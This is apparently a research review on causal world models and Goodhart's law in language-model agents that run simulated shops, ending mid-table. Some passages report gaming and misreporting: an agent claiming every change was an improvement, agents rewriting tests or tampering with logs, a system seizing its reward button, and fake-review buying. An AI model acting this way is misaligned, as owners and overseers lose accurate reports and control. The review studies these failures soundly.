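# Common-Sense and Causal World Models in Language-Model Agents Acting over Long Horizons

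## Background: agents, world models and causal knowledge

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, repeatedly observes its surroundings, calls tools and acts toward a goal until the task is over. A tool is any function that the surrounding software offers the model, such as a database query or a purchase order, and the model uses what the tool returns to choose its next step. Most tests of agents in commerce stop once a conversation or transaction is finished, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which one agent services 20 vending sites. But a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards, so researchers have begun to put agents in charge of simulated shops and companies for months of simulated time. Such an agent needs some understanding of how its surroundings change, and in particular which changes its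 own actions cause.

### A shop for a year

An agent might run a neighbourhood food shop for a year. Every morning it would open a dashboard showing yesterday's revenue, units sold, stock on hand, cash in the bank and a customer rating. It would then order from suppliers, set prices, add a few lines to a notes file and close the day. Existing tests resemble this imaginary shop. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler that an agent runs for 90 mornings with a status dashboard, a set of sales records and a notebook. In *MerchantBench* (2026), the agent runs an online store for 365 simulated days and receives a compact report every twelve hours.

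The goal is the result the owner wants, here profit at the end of the year. Units sold are a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that the agent may pursue instead of the goal because the dashboard shows it every morning and does not show the year's profit. Units sold and profit usually rise together. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test in which models ran a simulated vending machine, the ranking of models by units sold broadly matched their ranking by final net worth. But an agent can always sell more bread by pricing it below cost, which reduces profit. This divergence between proxy and goal is known as Goodhart's law.

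Even a test's official score can be a proxy. Vending-Bench counts unsold stock at its wholesale price, so goods that nobody will buy still add to net worth. Bansal and colleagues' grader avoids this by writing off closing stock that is not projected to sell before it expires. It also deducts a reserve when earlier short deliveries have reduced customers' orders.

The horizon is the number of steps, or the amount of simulated time, that the agent's decisions must cover. For the shop it is 365 days. The number of steps can be much larger than the number of days. SMB Bench, for example, allows up to 60 tool calls a morning, or 5,400 over its 90 days. Long horizons matter mainly because of delayed consequences, which are effects that appear long after the decision that caused them. For example, a café that receives half its order in May might buy less in June without complaining.

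The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts. A test score depends on both the model and the harness, which is why MerchantBench ran the same eight models under two harnesses. The harness can also limit what the agent remembers. In SMB Bench, each morning starts as a fresh conversation, so the agent loses whatever it worked out the day before unless it wrote it in a notebook limited to 32,000 bytes.

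A policy is any rule for choosing actions from the available information, and regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy. Nobody can compute the best policy for a realistic shop, so testers use stand-ins. A fixed-rule baseline is a simple hand-written policy without a language model. The one in SMB Bench uses the past 14 days of sales to buy enough stock from the cheapest supplier to cover the delivery time plus a day and a half, and it earns $6,412 a quarter on average. An oracle is a reference policy with stated advantages. The one in SMB Bench has foresight and earns $16,923. Measured against this oracle, the fixed rule has a regret of about $10,500, which is more than any buyer without foresight could have recovered.

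### What the agent cannot see

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets it out in a form that fits the shop well. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which depends on the state of the world but need not reveal all of it, and then picks an action. The world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action (the Markov property), and the agent collects a reward, such as the day's change in the value of the business. The agent's policy maps the whole history of observations and actions to the next action, and the aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the horizon.

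Hidden state is the part of the world that affects outcomes but that the agent can only infer from indirect evidence. For example, a shop's sales log doesn't record customers who wanted bread and found none, so a day without bread to sell looks the same as a day when nobody wanted any. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), in which an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, hides customers' satisfaction and willingness to pay. The agent has to infer them from cancellations, support data and social-media posts. *KiranaBench* (2026) hides the whole shop from the agent managing it, which has only the reports of three other agents to go on, and those reports may be wrong.

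The textbook way to handle hidden state is for the agent to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in, and to revise it after every observation. A language-model agent has no explicit table of these probabilities unless someone builds one for it. It has the text in its context, its notes and any records it queries. Zhu notes that history is useful even when an agent sees the present state completely, because an agent that does not know the rules of its environment can learn them from past changes.

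### Three meanings of "world model"

Broadly defined, a world model is whatever lets an agent predict how its surroundings will change, including under its own actions. Zhu writes that the term's meaning "remains surprisingly ambiguous". *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its generated images look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. For the shop, it helps to distinguish tracking the present, predicting the next state and knowing causes.

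Tracking the present state means knowing how much milk is in the cooler now and which delivery is on its way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define "world model" in this sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They ask whether a simple function can recover a state of the world from a network's internal activity, such as a rough floor plan from the network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. They deliberately exclude the effects of actions. They also don't infer a world model from good performance, since a lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything worth calling a model of the game.

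Predicting the next state given an action is a different ability. An example is predicting what the cooler will hold on Friday if the agent orders 40 crates today. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) call this kind of predictor a world model in *General agents contain world models*, and they prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned one if it sees the full state.

A causal model is a world model that predicts what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, not only which things tend to occur together. When an agent sees everything relevant, predicting the results of actions is nearly the same as knowing their effects, because no unseen factor can cause both an action and its apparent result. When some of the state is hidden, the two can differ. For example, an agent that has studied a previous manager's records may forecast sales very well while that manager stays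 in charge, but badly once the agent starts making its own choices.

The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the same gap in terms of design. It argues that an internal state good enough for forecasting may not support questions about alternatives unless it is divided into separate mechanisms, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. For example, a higher bread price should change demand for bread but not the day the milk arrives. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (2026) tests forecasts inside a strategy game, requiring a world model to predict what is visible, infer what is hidden and anticipate interventions. Li, Yu and colleagues warn in that paper that an accurate forecast does not by itself show that the beliefs behind it are correct.

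### Seeing, doing and looking back

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions of this sort into a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest is association, such as whether the agent should expect to sell a lot of butter on a day when the shop sells a lot of bread. The agent can answer this from past sales, and the notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. The second level is intervention, such as what will happen to bread sales if the agent doubles the price. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(X = x)), where "do" marks that someone set X instead of observing it. The highest level is counterfactuals, such as whether the café would still be buying in June if the shop had delivered its full order in May. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*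 (2026) notes that interventional questions typically look forward and counterfactual ones look back.

Information from a lower level cannot in general answer a question from a higher one, however much of it there is. A small invented example shows why. Suppose the shop sells ice cream at a high or a low price, with these average daily sales:

| | Hot day | Cool day |
|---|---|---|
| High price | 80 | 20 |
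| Low price | 100 | 40 |

Half of all days are hot. On a hot day, ice cream sales are 100 at the low price and 80 at the high price. On a cool day, they are 40 and 20. The previous manager charged the high price on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool ones, so recorded sales average 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 on high-price days and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52 on low-price days. An agent that treats this correlation as causal will conclude that a higher price increases sales, although it reduces them by 20 in either kind of weather.

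The correct calculation weights each kind of weather by how common it is overall, not by how common it was on days with that price. In symbols, with z for the weather, P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summing over z. It gives 50 sales at the high price and 70 at the low one.

This works only if the agent has a record of the weather and knows that weather, and nothing else, influenced both the price and the sales. It can't get any of this from the sales figures. Pearl points out that for exactly this arrangement of three variables, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions. The agent can instead run an experiment, tossing a coin every morning for a few weeks and setting the price accordingly.

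Experiments in a real shop do not settle counterfactuals about a particular case, because nobody can run the same month again. SMB Bench is a simulator, so researchers can reload any saved morning, change the order and compare what follows.

Pearl also concluded in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. His result about what data can establish still holds, but his conclusion about machines does not automatically apply to language models, because their training text, as Zhu observes, is full of descriptions of actions and their results. A model trained on a thousand accounts of price rises can draw on more than the shop's own sales log, but tests are needed to show whether it uses those accounts well.

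### What nobody writes into the task

For these agents, common sense is everyday knowledge of goods, people, money and time that the task doesn't spell out. A human shopkeeper already knows that hot weather sells ice cream, that milk goes off, that money spent on crisps can't also pay the rent, and that the week before Christmas is different from the week after. In *KiranaBench*, customers and suppliers use English, Hindi or a mixture of both, and a supplier refuses an e-mail in a language it cannot read.

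Li, Viégas and Wattenberg fairly count "common sense" among the vague notions they want to move beyond. Chu and colleagues define it a little more precisely by separating it from world modelling and tying it to judgements about what persists, what is relevant and what must not break. Its use in the shop is fairly specific. It supplies causal assumptions that the data cannot, and it gives the agent reason to distrust a record of zero sales when stock is also zero.

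### Does an agent need an internal model?

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early mobile robots such as Shakey, built in the late 1960s, worked this way. They sensed the room, mapped it, used the map to plan and then moved. They were extremely slow, even in mostly static rooms that engineers had prepared for them.

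Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew the opposite lesson, that a robot does better to keep consulting its sensors than to maintain an internal copy of its surroundings. "The world is its own best model," he wrote in *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991). His laboratory's robot Herbert could find a soda can, pick it up and carry it back to where it had started, yet it kept no information for longer than three seconds. It found its way back by following one set of turning rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were closed around a can. It did not plan paths or build maps, although observers thought it did.

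Brooks objected to a central, symbolic description of the world but accepted partial models that serve a particular task, though critics often said he rejected all representation. Toto, another robot from his laboratory, built a map of landmarks and navigated by it. Brooks believed that his approach could extend to human intelligence, and he called this an empirical question.

On the other side, Quanta Magazine lists Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio among the researchers who consider world models essential. As a reason to want one, its article describes a language model trained on routes through Manhattan. The model gave nearly perfect directions without a coherent street map, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. A theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved in 1970 offers weaker support, because Li, Viégas and Wattenberg judge its premises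 highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Conant and Ashby took it to show that a minimal regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

The shop example partly supports both sides. Brooks is right that counting the milk crates every morning works better than remembering how many there should be. The fixed rule in SMB Bench, somewhat in the spirit of Brooks, keeps no notes and never changes, yet it earned more than 13 of the 16 language models that Bansal and colleagues tested. But whoever wrote the rule knew that sales understate demand when shelves are empty and built in a correction, so its design contains causal knowledge. Herbert also worked in a world whose signals arrived within seconds, whereas a shopkeeper who waits for signs that the café is unhappy learns of it only after the orders have stopped.

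Three questions follow. Why does an agent that pursues a visible number so often fail to achieve the result its owner wanted? How can testers measure that failure and distinguish a wrong belief from a knowing-doing gap, in which the agent states the correct diagnosis but does not act on it? And what prevents the failure: a simulator to consult, code, written procedures, or training on the consequences of earlier decisions?

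## Why a proxy metric fails once an agent acts on it

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither statement explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which illustrates all four with basketball.

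| Variant | What goes wrong | Basketball example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest proxy value also picks lucky errors | A random seven-footer probably plays worse than a 6′3″ star |
| Extremal | Extreme proxy values occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Somebody raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal | A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
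| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals manipulates the proxy | Hopeful professionals lie about their height |

All four can happen in a shop. An agent that picks the supplier with the best trial week is selecting partly for luck, so it should expect a worse second week. Busier days may be more profitable at ordinary prices, but not when customers come for bread priced below cost. A supplier who learns that the agent ranks suppliers by punctuality may start recording late deliveries as on time.

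The regressional kind is unavoidable with an imperfect proxy, but mild. The option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, though the chooser should expect less from it than its score suggests. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that the variants tend to appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, an agent doesn't have to be very powerful to run into the causal kind.

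*Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives a way to recognize the causal problem, which disappears if one selects situations where the proxy is already high instead of making it high. An investor who buys the best-reviewed shop in town is selecting, and needs P(G | M), where G is the goal and M is the metric. An agent that gets more good reviews for the shop it already runs is intervening on M, so it needs P(G | do(M)) instead.

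Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of causal failure, which differ in where the agent intervenes:

- In metric manipulation, it sets the metric directly. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades, and the shop's equivalent is buying fake reviews.
- In an intermediary intervention, it changes something that lies between the goal and the metric. A free chocolate, handed over with the feedback card, improves the customer's mood and the score but not the service.
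- In a shared-cause intervention, it changes something that drives both. This may well help the goal, but the metric becomes less informative afterwards. If a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, their scores on two different tests will probably correlate less than before, because a skill that used to set pupils apart on both tests no longer does.

Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, and that most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem. An agent that sets prices, places orders and runs promotions for a year does act in that kind of environment.

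### Buying good reviews

A small invented model shows how large the difference can be. Service quality Z is normally distributed across shops, with mean 0 and variance 1. A shop's monthly profit G, in thousands of dollars above or below the average, depends only on service, with G = Z. Its review score is M = Z + noise, where the noise is also normal, with variance 1, and independent of Z.

An investor sees a shop with a score of 4, which is rare: only about one shop in 430 scores that high. The best prediction of its profit is

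E[G | M = 4] = Cov(G, M) / Var(M) × 4 = ½ × 4 = 2.

Service and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of an unusually high score is luck. This is the regressional effect, and the investor can correct for it exactly.

Now an agent running an average shop buys reviews until the score is 4. The score no longer depends on service quality, so it carries no information about it, and E[G | do(M = 4)] = E[Z] = 0. On average, the shop loses what it paid for the reviews. If the agent had instead raised service quality to 4, expected profit would have been 4 before costs, and the score would also have averaged 4. A score of 4 can therefore go with an expected profit of 2, 0 or 4, depending on how it came about.

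Even the good strategy has a side effect, Manheim and Garrabrant's shared-cause problem. Once the agent holds service steady at 4, all remaining variation in the score is noise, so an agent that keeps adjusting its staffing to last week's reviews is reacting to noise.

Raising a proxy can sometimes advance the goal. Strangers read reviews, so a higher score may bring in customers whatever the service is like. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for a goal that the metric partly causes. With that effect added, the model becomes G = Z + 0.25M. Observing a score of 4 now predicts a profit of 2 + 1 = 3, while buying that score produces a profit of 1, before costs.

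Whether to buy depends on the price. Suppose the first reviews are cheap, because happy customers only need a reminder, and later ones cost more and more, so that raising the score from 0 to m costs 0.05m². The net gain, in thousands of dollars a month, is 0.25m − 0.05m². It peaks at about $310 a month when m = 2.5, then falls to $200 at m = 4 and zero at m = 5. Above 5, the agent loses money.

An agent that estimates the effect from other shops' records will find that each extra point of score goes with 0.75 of extra profit. Only 0.25 of that comes from the reviews themselves, and the other 0.5 reflects service. If the agent attributes the whole 0.75 to reviews, it will maximize 0.75m − 0.05m², pay to raise its score to 7.5, and lose about $940 a month. *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it. That advice is good but not quite enough,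 because the proxy does cause the goal in this version, and the agent still loses money by overestimating the size of the effect.

### The dog and the barometer

A learning algorithm can make this mistake even when its reward is the true goal. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a dog in Scotland decides whether to wear a coat on its walk. Air pressure determines the next period's weather with 90% reliability. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. The barometer also has a button that sets its reading to high. The dog earns 8 points for going out in the sun without a coat and 4 for wearing a coat in the rain. It loses 8 points for wearing a coat in the sun or going without one in the rain, and 1 point for each period it spends waiting indoors or pressing the button.

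Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. When the pressure was hidden, DQN (a deep Q-network, which learns from stored past experience) learned in all ten runs to press the button if the barometer read low, then go out without a coat. A2C (an actor-critic method, which learns only from the policy it is currently following) learned in all ten runs to wait for a high reading. DQN averaged 2.05 points and A2C averaged 4.15.

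The gap arises because the chance of sun is 82% after a genuine high reading, which makes going out without a coat worth about 5.1 points, whereas after a button press the chance is 50% and going out without a coat is worth nothing on average. When Ashton gave DQN the pressure as an input, DQN found the best policy every time. In a second experiment, where pressure tended to persist from one period to the next, DQN again learned to press the button in all ten runs when pressure was hidden. The gap was wider there, at 0.87 points against 3.58.

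Ashton suggests, but did not test, that DQN mixes up the rewards that follow genuine high readings with those that follow faked ones because its pool of experience doesn't record whether a button press came before each reading. The experiment is a poor guide to what current agents can do because it used small networks that received only the present state and not their own previous action. A language-model agent normally has its earlier actions in its context, but it can lose them. If the harness starts a fresh conversation every morning and yesterday's notes don't mention a half-price promotion, the agent could mistake the resulting jump in sales for a rise in demand.

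### How hard one can select on a proxy

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law has mostly studied how selecting only the options with the highest metric M affects the goal G. The usual model is M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between the metric and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect on G depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur.

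If the goal G and the discrepancy ξ are independent and both normal, the correlation between metric and goal among the top options falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy is exponential, G improves up to a point and then stays level, so further selection neither helps nor harms. Selection is dangerous when the discrepancy has a power-law tail heavier than the goal's, which makes huge errors rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. An extreme score then nearly always comes from an extreme error. Among the top options, the correlation can turn negative, in which case stricter selection lowers G.

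El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive rough limits on how selective an agent can safely be in such heavy-tailed cases. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from less than about the top half of options can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which is unlikely for any metric on a shop's dashboard.

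Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They also sorted the outcomes by what happens to the expected goal as selection on the metric becomes extreme:

- With no Goodhart effect, the goal goes to its maximum and the metric stays informative.
- In the benign case, the metric stops being informative among the top options, but the goal still goes to its maximum.
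- In the weak case, the expected goal stays stuck below its maximum.
- In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "weak" for a correlation that vanishes and "strong" for one that turns negative. Normally distributed variables give the benign case even when the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other, provided the goal varies more than the discrepancy. For the strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which large discrepancies are most likely where the goal is small. Something similar would happen if the shops with the worst service bought the most fake reviews, because the highest scores would then belong mainly to bad shops. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so light tails are not reliably safe when the discrepancy and the goal are linked.

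These theorems model optimization as conditioning on M > m, which describes the investor choosing among existing shops but not an agent that changes the metric itself. In the first review model, the variables are normal and independent, so when the investor selects shops by score, expected profit keeps rising at half the rate of the score. Buying reviews in the same model does not increase profit, however high it pushes the score. A good result for selection therefore doesn't show that an agent can safely set the metric itself.

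El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider algorithms that change their own surroundings, which is closer to the agent's situation. They suggest that this feedback might itself produce heavy-tailed discrepancies between performance in testing and in use. They also show a strong Goodhart effect in a very simple simulation of a recommender system that shifts its user's tastes.

### Restocking onions

A proxy can also fail when the agent cannot fake it. Bansal and colleagues began training in SMB Bench, their simulated wholesaler, with the narrow skill of restocking onions while allowing for demand that sales records miss when stock runs out. They scored each morning's onion decision separately, comparing its local margin with that of the fixed buying rule. This proxy seems sensible because a buyer who restocks every item well should run a profitable business.

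Training reliably raised the onion score on the business used for training, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the gains did not transfer to other businesses. Bansal and colleagues do not report the size of either change.

They traced the cause with the help of produce wholesalers, and it lies in what onions share with everything else:

- Suppliers charge dispatch fees on orders below a minimum, so the right onion order depends on what else is going on the truck.
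- Stock ages over several days, so one morning's order affects the following mornings' spoilage and markdowns.
- Onions, other produce and emergency purchases all draw on the same cash.

The onion score left out these costs, so it favoured aggressive orders, some of which did not fit in the warehouse. In early prototypes, up to 306 cases were refused at the loading dock in a quarter.

This case differs from the barometer because ordering onions does cause onion sales. The reward designers had a correct causal model of one product but left out its effects on the rest of the business. To correct this, they scored complete runs to the end of the quarter, using a single profit figure that includes refusal fees, dispatch fees and spoiled stock.

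### An agent that approves its own work

A proxy can be a language model's favourable verdict rather than a number on a dashboard. An agent working alone for weeks needs some way to decide whether its last change was an improvement, and the easiest way is to ask a language model, often the agent itself. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested how well this works by asking an agent to improve a website's sign-up pages.

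Park and Choi compared three evaluators using the same agent, with three runs for each evaluator. In each run, the agent made six successive changes to a site, and after each change the evaluator decided whether to keep it or restore the previous version. Simulated users decided whether to sign up based on four features of the site: a clear call to action, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. Park and Choi checked at the start of every run that the agent could not reach the simulator. The first evaluator trusted the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, and was told to demand evidence and reject by default. The third accepted a change only if the actual number of sign-ups increased.

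The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56% of them, sign-ups did not rise.

| Evaluator | Share of accepted changes that did not help | Best sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the files | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Actual sign-up count | 0% (by construction) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All runs started from about 33 sign-ups, so every arrangement made progress at first, and problems appeared later. In one run that relied on the agent's own report, the first three changes removed needless steps and rewrote a weak landing page, raising sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three followed standard marketing advice, adding a line about other customers, an e-mail box and a testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91.

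The stronger model was better at telling good changes from bad, but it still accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 37.5% of those that did. It approved a decorated page header that lost 23 sign-ups by making the page heavier. The model could read the page's size from the files, but nothing in them showed how much size mattered to these users. It made no such errors on a control task, where success meant meeting five written requirements that it could check. Even on that task, half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report achieved nothing.

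The model judged each change by what usually goes with good websites, whereas the sign-up count measured the change's effect. The third evaluator was in effect running a small experiment every cycle. Showing the agent the sign-up counts made little difference. When Park and Choi told it only "accepted" or "rejected", it still reached 110 sign-ups on average.

This was a pilot with one agent, three runs per arrangement and invented users, and the 56% would change if the users cared about different things. Park and Choi also changed their main measure. They had planned to count only accepted changes with an effect of exactly zero, and by that definition all three evaluators score 0%, because every bad change in this task did damage. The new definition is more sensible, but switching to it weakens their claim to have confirmed a prediction made in advance.

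The sign-up count is also a proxy. When the agent removed the e-mail verification step, sign-ups rose, and the count-based evaluator would have kept the change. The stronger model's response was that the change would only add unverified accounts, an objection a sensible business owner might also have raised.

Park and Choi started this work after watching an agent loop run a real consumer website for six weeks. The loop evaluated 57 of its own cycles and accepted all of them, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It identified the stagnation, but its criterion for success was a new piece of analysis, and identifying the stagnation counted as one. A single anonymous case without a control proves little, but the agent does not seem to have failed for lack of knowledge about websites.

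### Ignorance and gaming

An agent can pursue a proxy at the expense of the owner's goal through ignorance or through gaming. An ignorant agent would serve its own goal better if it knew more. Ashton's dog is an example, since the dog wants exactly the reward it is given, and pressing the button earns it less of that reward. An agent that is gaming understands that a higher score no longer serves the owner's goal, and pursues the score anyway. Ashton draws much the same distinction, noting that in most known failures of AI systems, the system maximized its metric rather than its programmer's purpose, which is a different problem from the dog's.

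Causal knowledge removes ignorance more or less by definition. Once the dog knows that the button does not affect the weather, it has no reason to press the button. An agent that wants profit will stop at 2.5 once it learns that each point of review score is worth 0.25, not 0.75.

The same knowledge can make matters worse if the agent wants only the score itself. In the first review model, where reviews have no effect on profit, suppose the agent's only aim is to raise the score at the lowest cost. It can raise the score by one point by improving service, for $500, or by buying reviews, for $100. As long as it knows only about service, it improves service, and the owner gains $1,000 of profit for every $500 spent. When it learns how review sites work, its picture of the world becomes more accurate, but it switches to buying reviews and the owner gets nothing for the money.

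Demski and Garrabrant make the general form of this argument with the example of a button that programmers press whenever the system does something they like. A system that learns to maximize button presses can do better by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want. Guarding the button only makes it harder to seize. Demski and Garrabrant find more promise in changing the agent's objective, so that it evaluates each plan by its present criterion instead of by how much reward it predicts it will eventually receive. A plan to tamper with the criterion then scores badly by that criterion. Somebody still has to specify a criterion worth keeping, and they do not claim to know how.

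Researchers usually call this kind of gaming reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) orders it by how much of the scoring process the model exploits. In the simplest cases, a model writes long or flattering answers because they tend to score well. In more advanced cases, it fabricates reasoning to support a guessed answer or exploits the known biases of the model that grades it. In the most extreme cases, an agent rewrites the tests or tampers with the logs that determine its score.

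Wang and colleagues also propose a reason why this gets worse as models improve. Any practical score is the same for many different behaviours, some good and some only superficial imitations, and a more capable model is better at finding the imitations. Consistent with this, Park and Choi summarize 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents pushed a flawed reward higher while the true reward fell, in some cases abruptly past a certain level of capability. SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark, measured how much better coding agents do on tests they can see than on hidden ones, and that gap grew steeply with the length of the task.

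This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of causal knowledge, because a more capable model is better at many things at once. The link is easiest to see at the far end of the survey's scale, where an agent rewrites a test. To benefit from doing this, the agent must correctly believe that intervening on the test file will change the score, whatever the quality of its program.

The onion experiment fits neither description neatly. The trained model did what its reward taught it to do, and the missing knowledge about trucks and cash should have been in the reward, which people had designed. Even a model that understood the whole warehouse would have over-ordered onions if it were rewarded only for onions. An observer who saw only the purchase orders could not tell whether the model over-ordered because of its reward or out of ignorance. A better test is to tell the agent the missing fact, for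 example that large onion orders use up the cash for everything else, and see whether its orders change.

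## What a capable agent must have learned

Several recent theorems generalize the idea of testing what an agent knows by watching how its choices change. They show that if an agent keeps choosing well across enough changes in its world, or across enough different goals, an observer who sees only its choices can reconstruct a model of that world, so the agent must already contain that information. Conant and Ashby sought a similar conclusion with their 1970 theorem about regulators, but Richens and colleagues point out that always taking the same action, whatever the state, can satisfy that theorem.

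### Good choices in a changed world

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision. Its environment is a causal network, which consists of a diagram showing which variables directly influence which others, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes its decision and receives a utility, such as the day's profit.

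The environment then shifts. A shift can fix a variable, for example by making the weather hot, or change it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding ten customers to however many would have come. It can also be a random choice among several such changes. The agent learns which shift has happened but cannot experiment before choosing. Knowing the shift makes the task easier, so an agent that had to detect the shift itself would need at least the same knowledge.

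Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The first is that the decision does not influence the variables that determine its payoff, as when ordering ice cream does not change the weather. The second is that the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment. If one order were best in all circumstances, the agent could choose it without knowing anything about the environment.

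Under these assumptions, if the agent chooses optimally after every possible shift, its choices determine the whole causal network behind its utility, including variables it never observes. If its choices fall slightly short of optimal, they determine an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links. When the shortfall is small, the error in the network grows in proportion to it. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct network can work out approximately optimal choices. The result covers almost all environments, except finely balanced ones, such as one where a variable changes how much profits vary but not their average.

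The proof finds the exact lottery at which the agent's choice flips. Suppose a large ice-cream order earns $100 on a busy day and loses $100 on a quiet one, while a small order breaks even on both. The observer knows these payoffs but not p, the probability that hot weather makes the day busy. The observer tells the agent that the weather will be hot with probability q, and that otherwise a street closure will keep customers away. An optimal agent places the small order when q is low and the large one when q is high. If it switches at q = 0.625, the two orders must be equally good there:

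0.625 × (100p − 100(1 − p)) = 0.375 × 100,

which gives p = 0.8. The observer can repeat this for cool weather, using a street festival that guarantees a crowd as the alternative, and might find a probability of 0.3. Because setting the weather changes the chance of a busy day, weather must be one of its causes.

The theorem also implies that no training method can produce an agent that handles every shift unless the training data or other assumptions reveal what causes what. An agent trained only on the previous manager's prices and sales would therefore fail under some shifts unless background knowledge supplied the missing causal information.

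Much of shopkeeping violates the assumption that decisions don't affect the environment, because today's order affects tomorrow's stock. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without this assumption. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The requirement that the agent cope with shifts in every variable is harder to meet. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply a less complete model.

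### Reading a model off either-or choices

Richens and colleagues keep the world fixed and vary the goals instead. Their world has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and its rules never change. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the length of the longest list. They consider agents that achieve every goal of depth up to n with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability.

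Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a supplier delivers each order on time with probability P. The observer asks the agent to either switch on the lights or open the blinds, and then place ten orders. If the agent switches on the lights, it achieves its goal when at most k orders arrive on time. If it opens the blinds, it achieves its goal when more than k do. The agent can't control the supplier, so its first action is in effect a bet on whether more than k orders will arrive on time.

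The observer asks for this bet with k = 0, then k = 1, and so on. If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six punctual deliveries is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 7, and the observer estimates P as 7/10. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because switching earlier or later would reduce its chance of success on at least one bet by more than a third. The observer needs to see only the agent's first action on each bet, not the deliveries.

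Ten trials make a goal of depth 21, and in general N trials make a goal of depth 2N + 1. With δ = 0.1, the largest possible errors are:

| True probability P | Depth 11 (5 trials) | Depth 101 (50 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

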